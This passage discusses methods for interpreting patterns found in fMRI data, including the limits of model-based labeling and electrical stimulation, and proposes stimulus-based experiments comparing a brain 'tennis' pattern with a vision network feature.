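Decomposing measured fMRI data comes closest to what researchers do with networks, as does factorising similarity matrices derived from brain data, as Mahner and colleagues did, because neither method uses image features or labels. After the decomposition, however, *BrainExplore* depends on models to describe the photographs, propose concepts and determine where they apply. If a pattern groups objects by a property those models don't detect, such as how heavy they would be to lift, it will get a low score or a misleading name. People could label the top images instead, as they did for the dimensions of the 162 vision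 networks, but they would miss properties they can't put into words.

Naming a pattern doesn't show that the brain uses it, and researchers can't remove the pattern to find out. Surgeons can stimulate the brain electrically while a patient is awake. Belkhir, Garcea and colleagues (2026) did this to map language in *Causal parametric language mapping with electrical stimulation during awake neurosurgery*. But the current affects all the tissue near the electrode, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) pattern is spread across many voxels that are also part of other patterns.

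A more practical test is to change the stimulus. Wasserman and colleagues say their new patterns still need targeted experiments to confirm them. For the "tennis" pattern, researchers could scan new people as they look at pictures of tennis players, other people with raised arms, and empty tennis courts. They could show the same pictures to a vision network with a "tennis" feature and check whether the feature and the brain pattern respond to the same ones.
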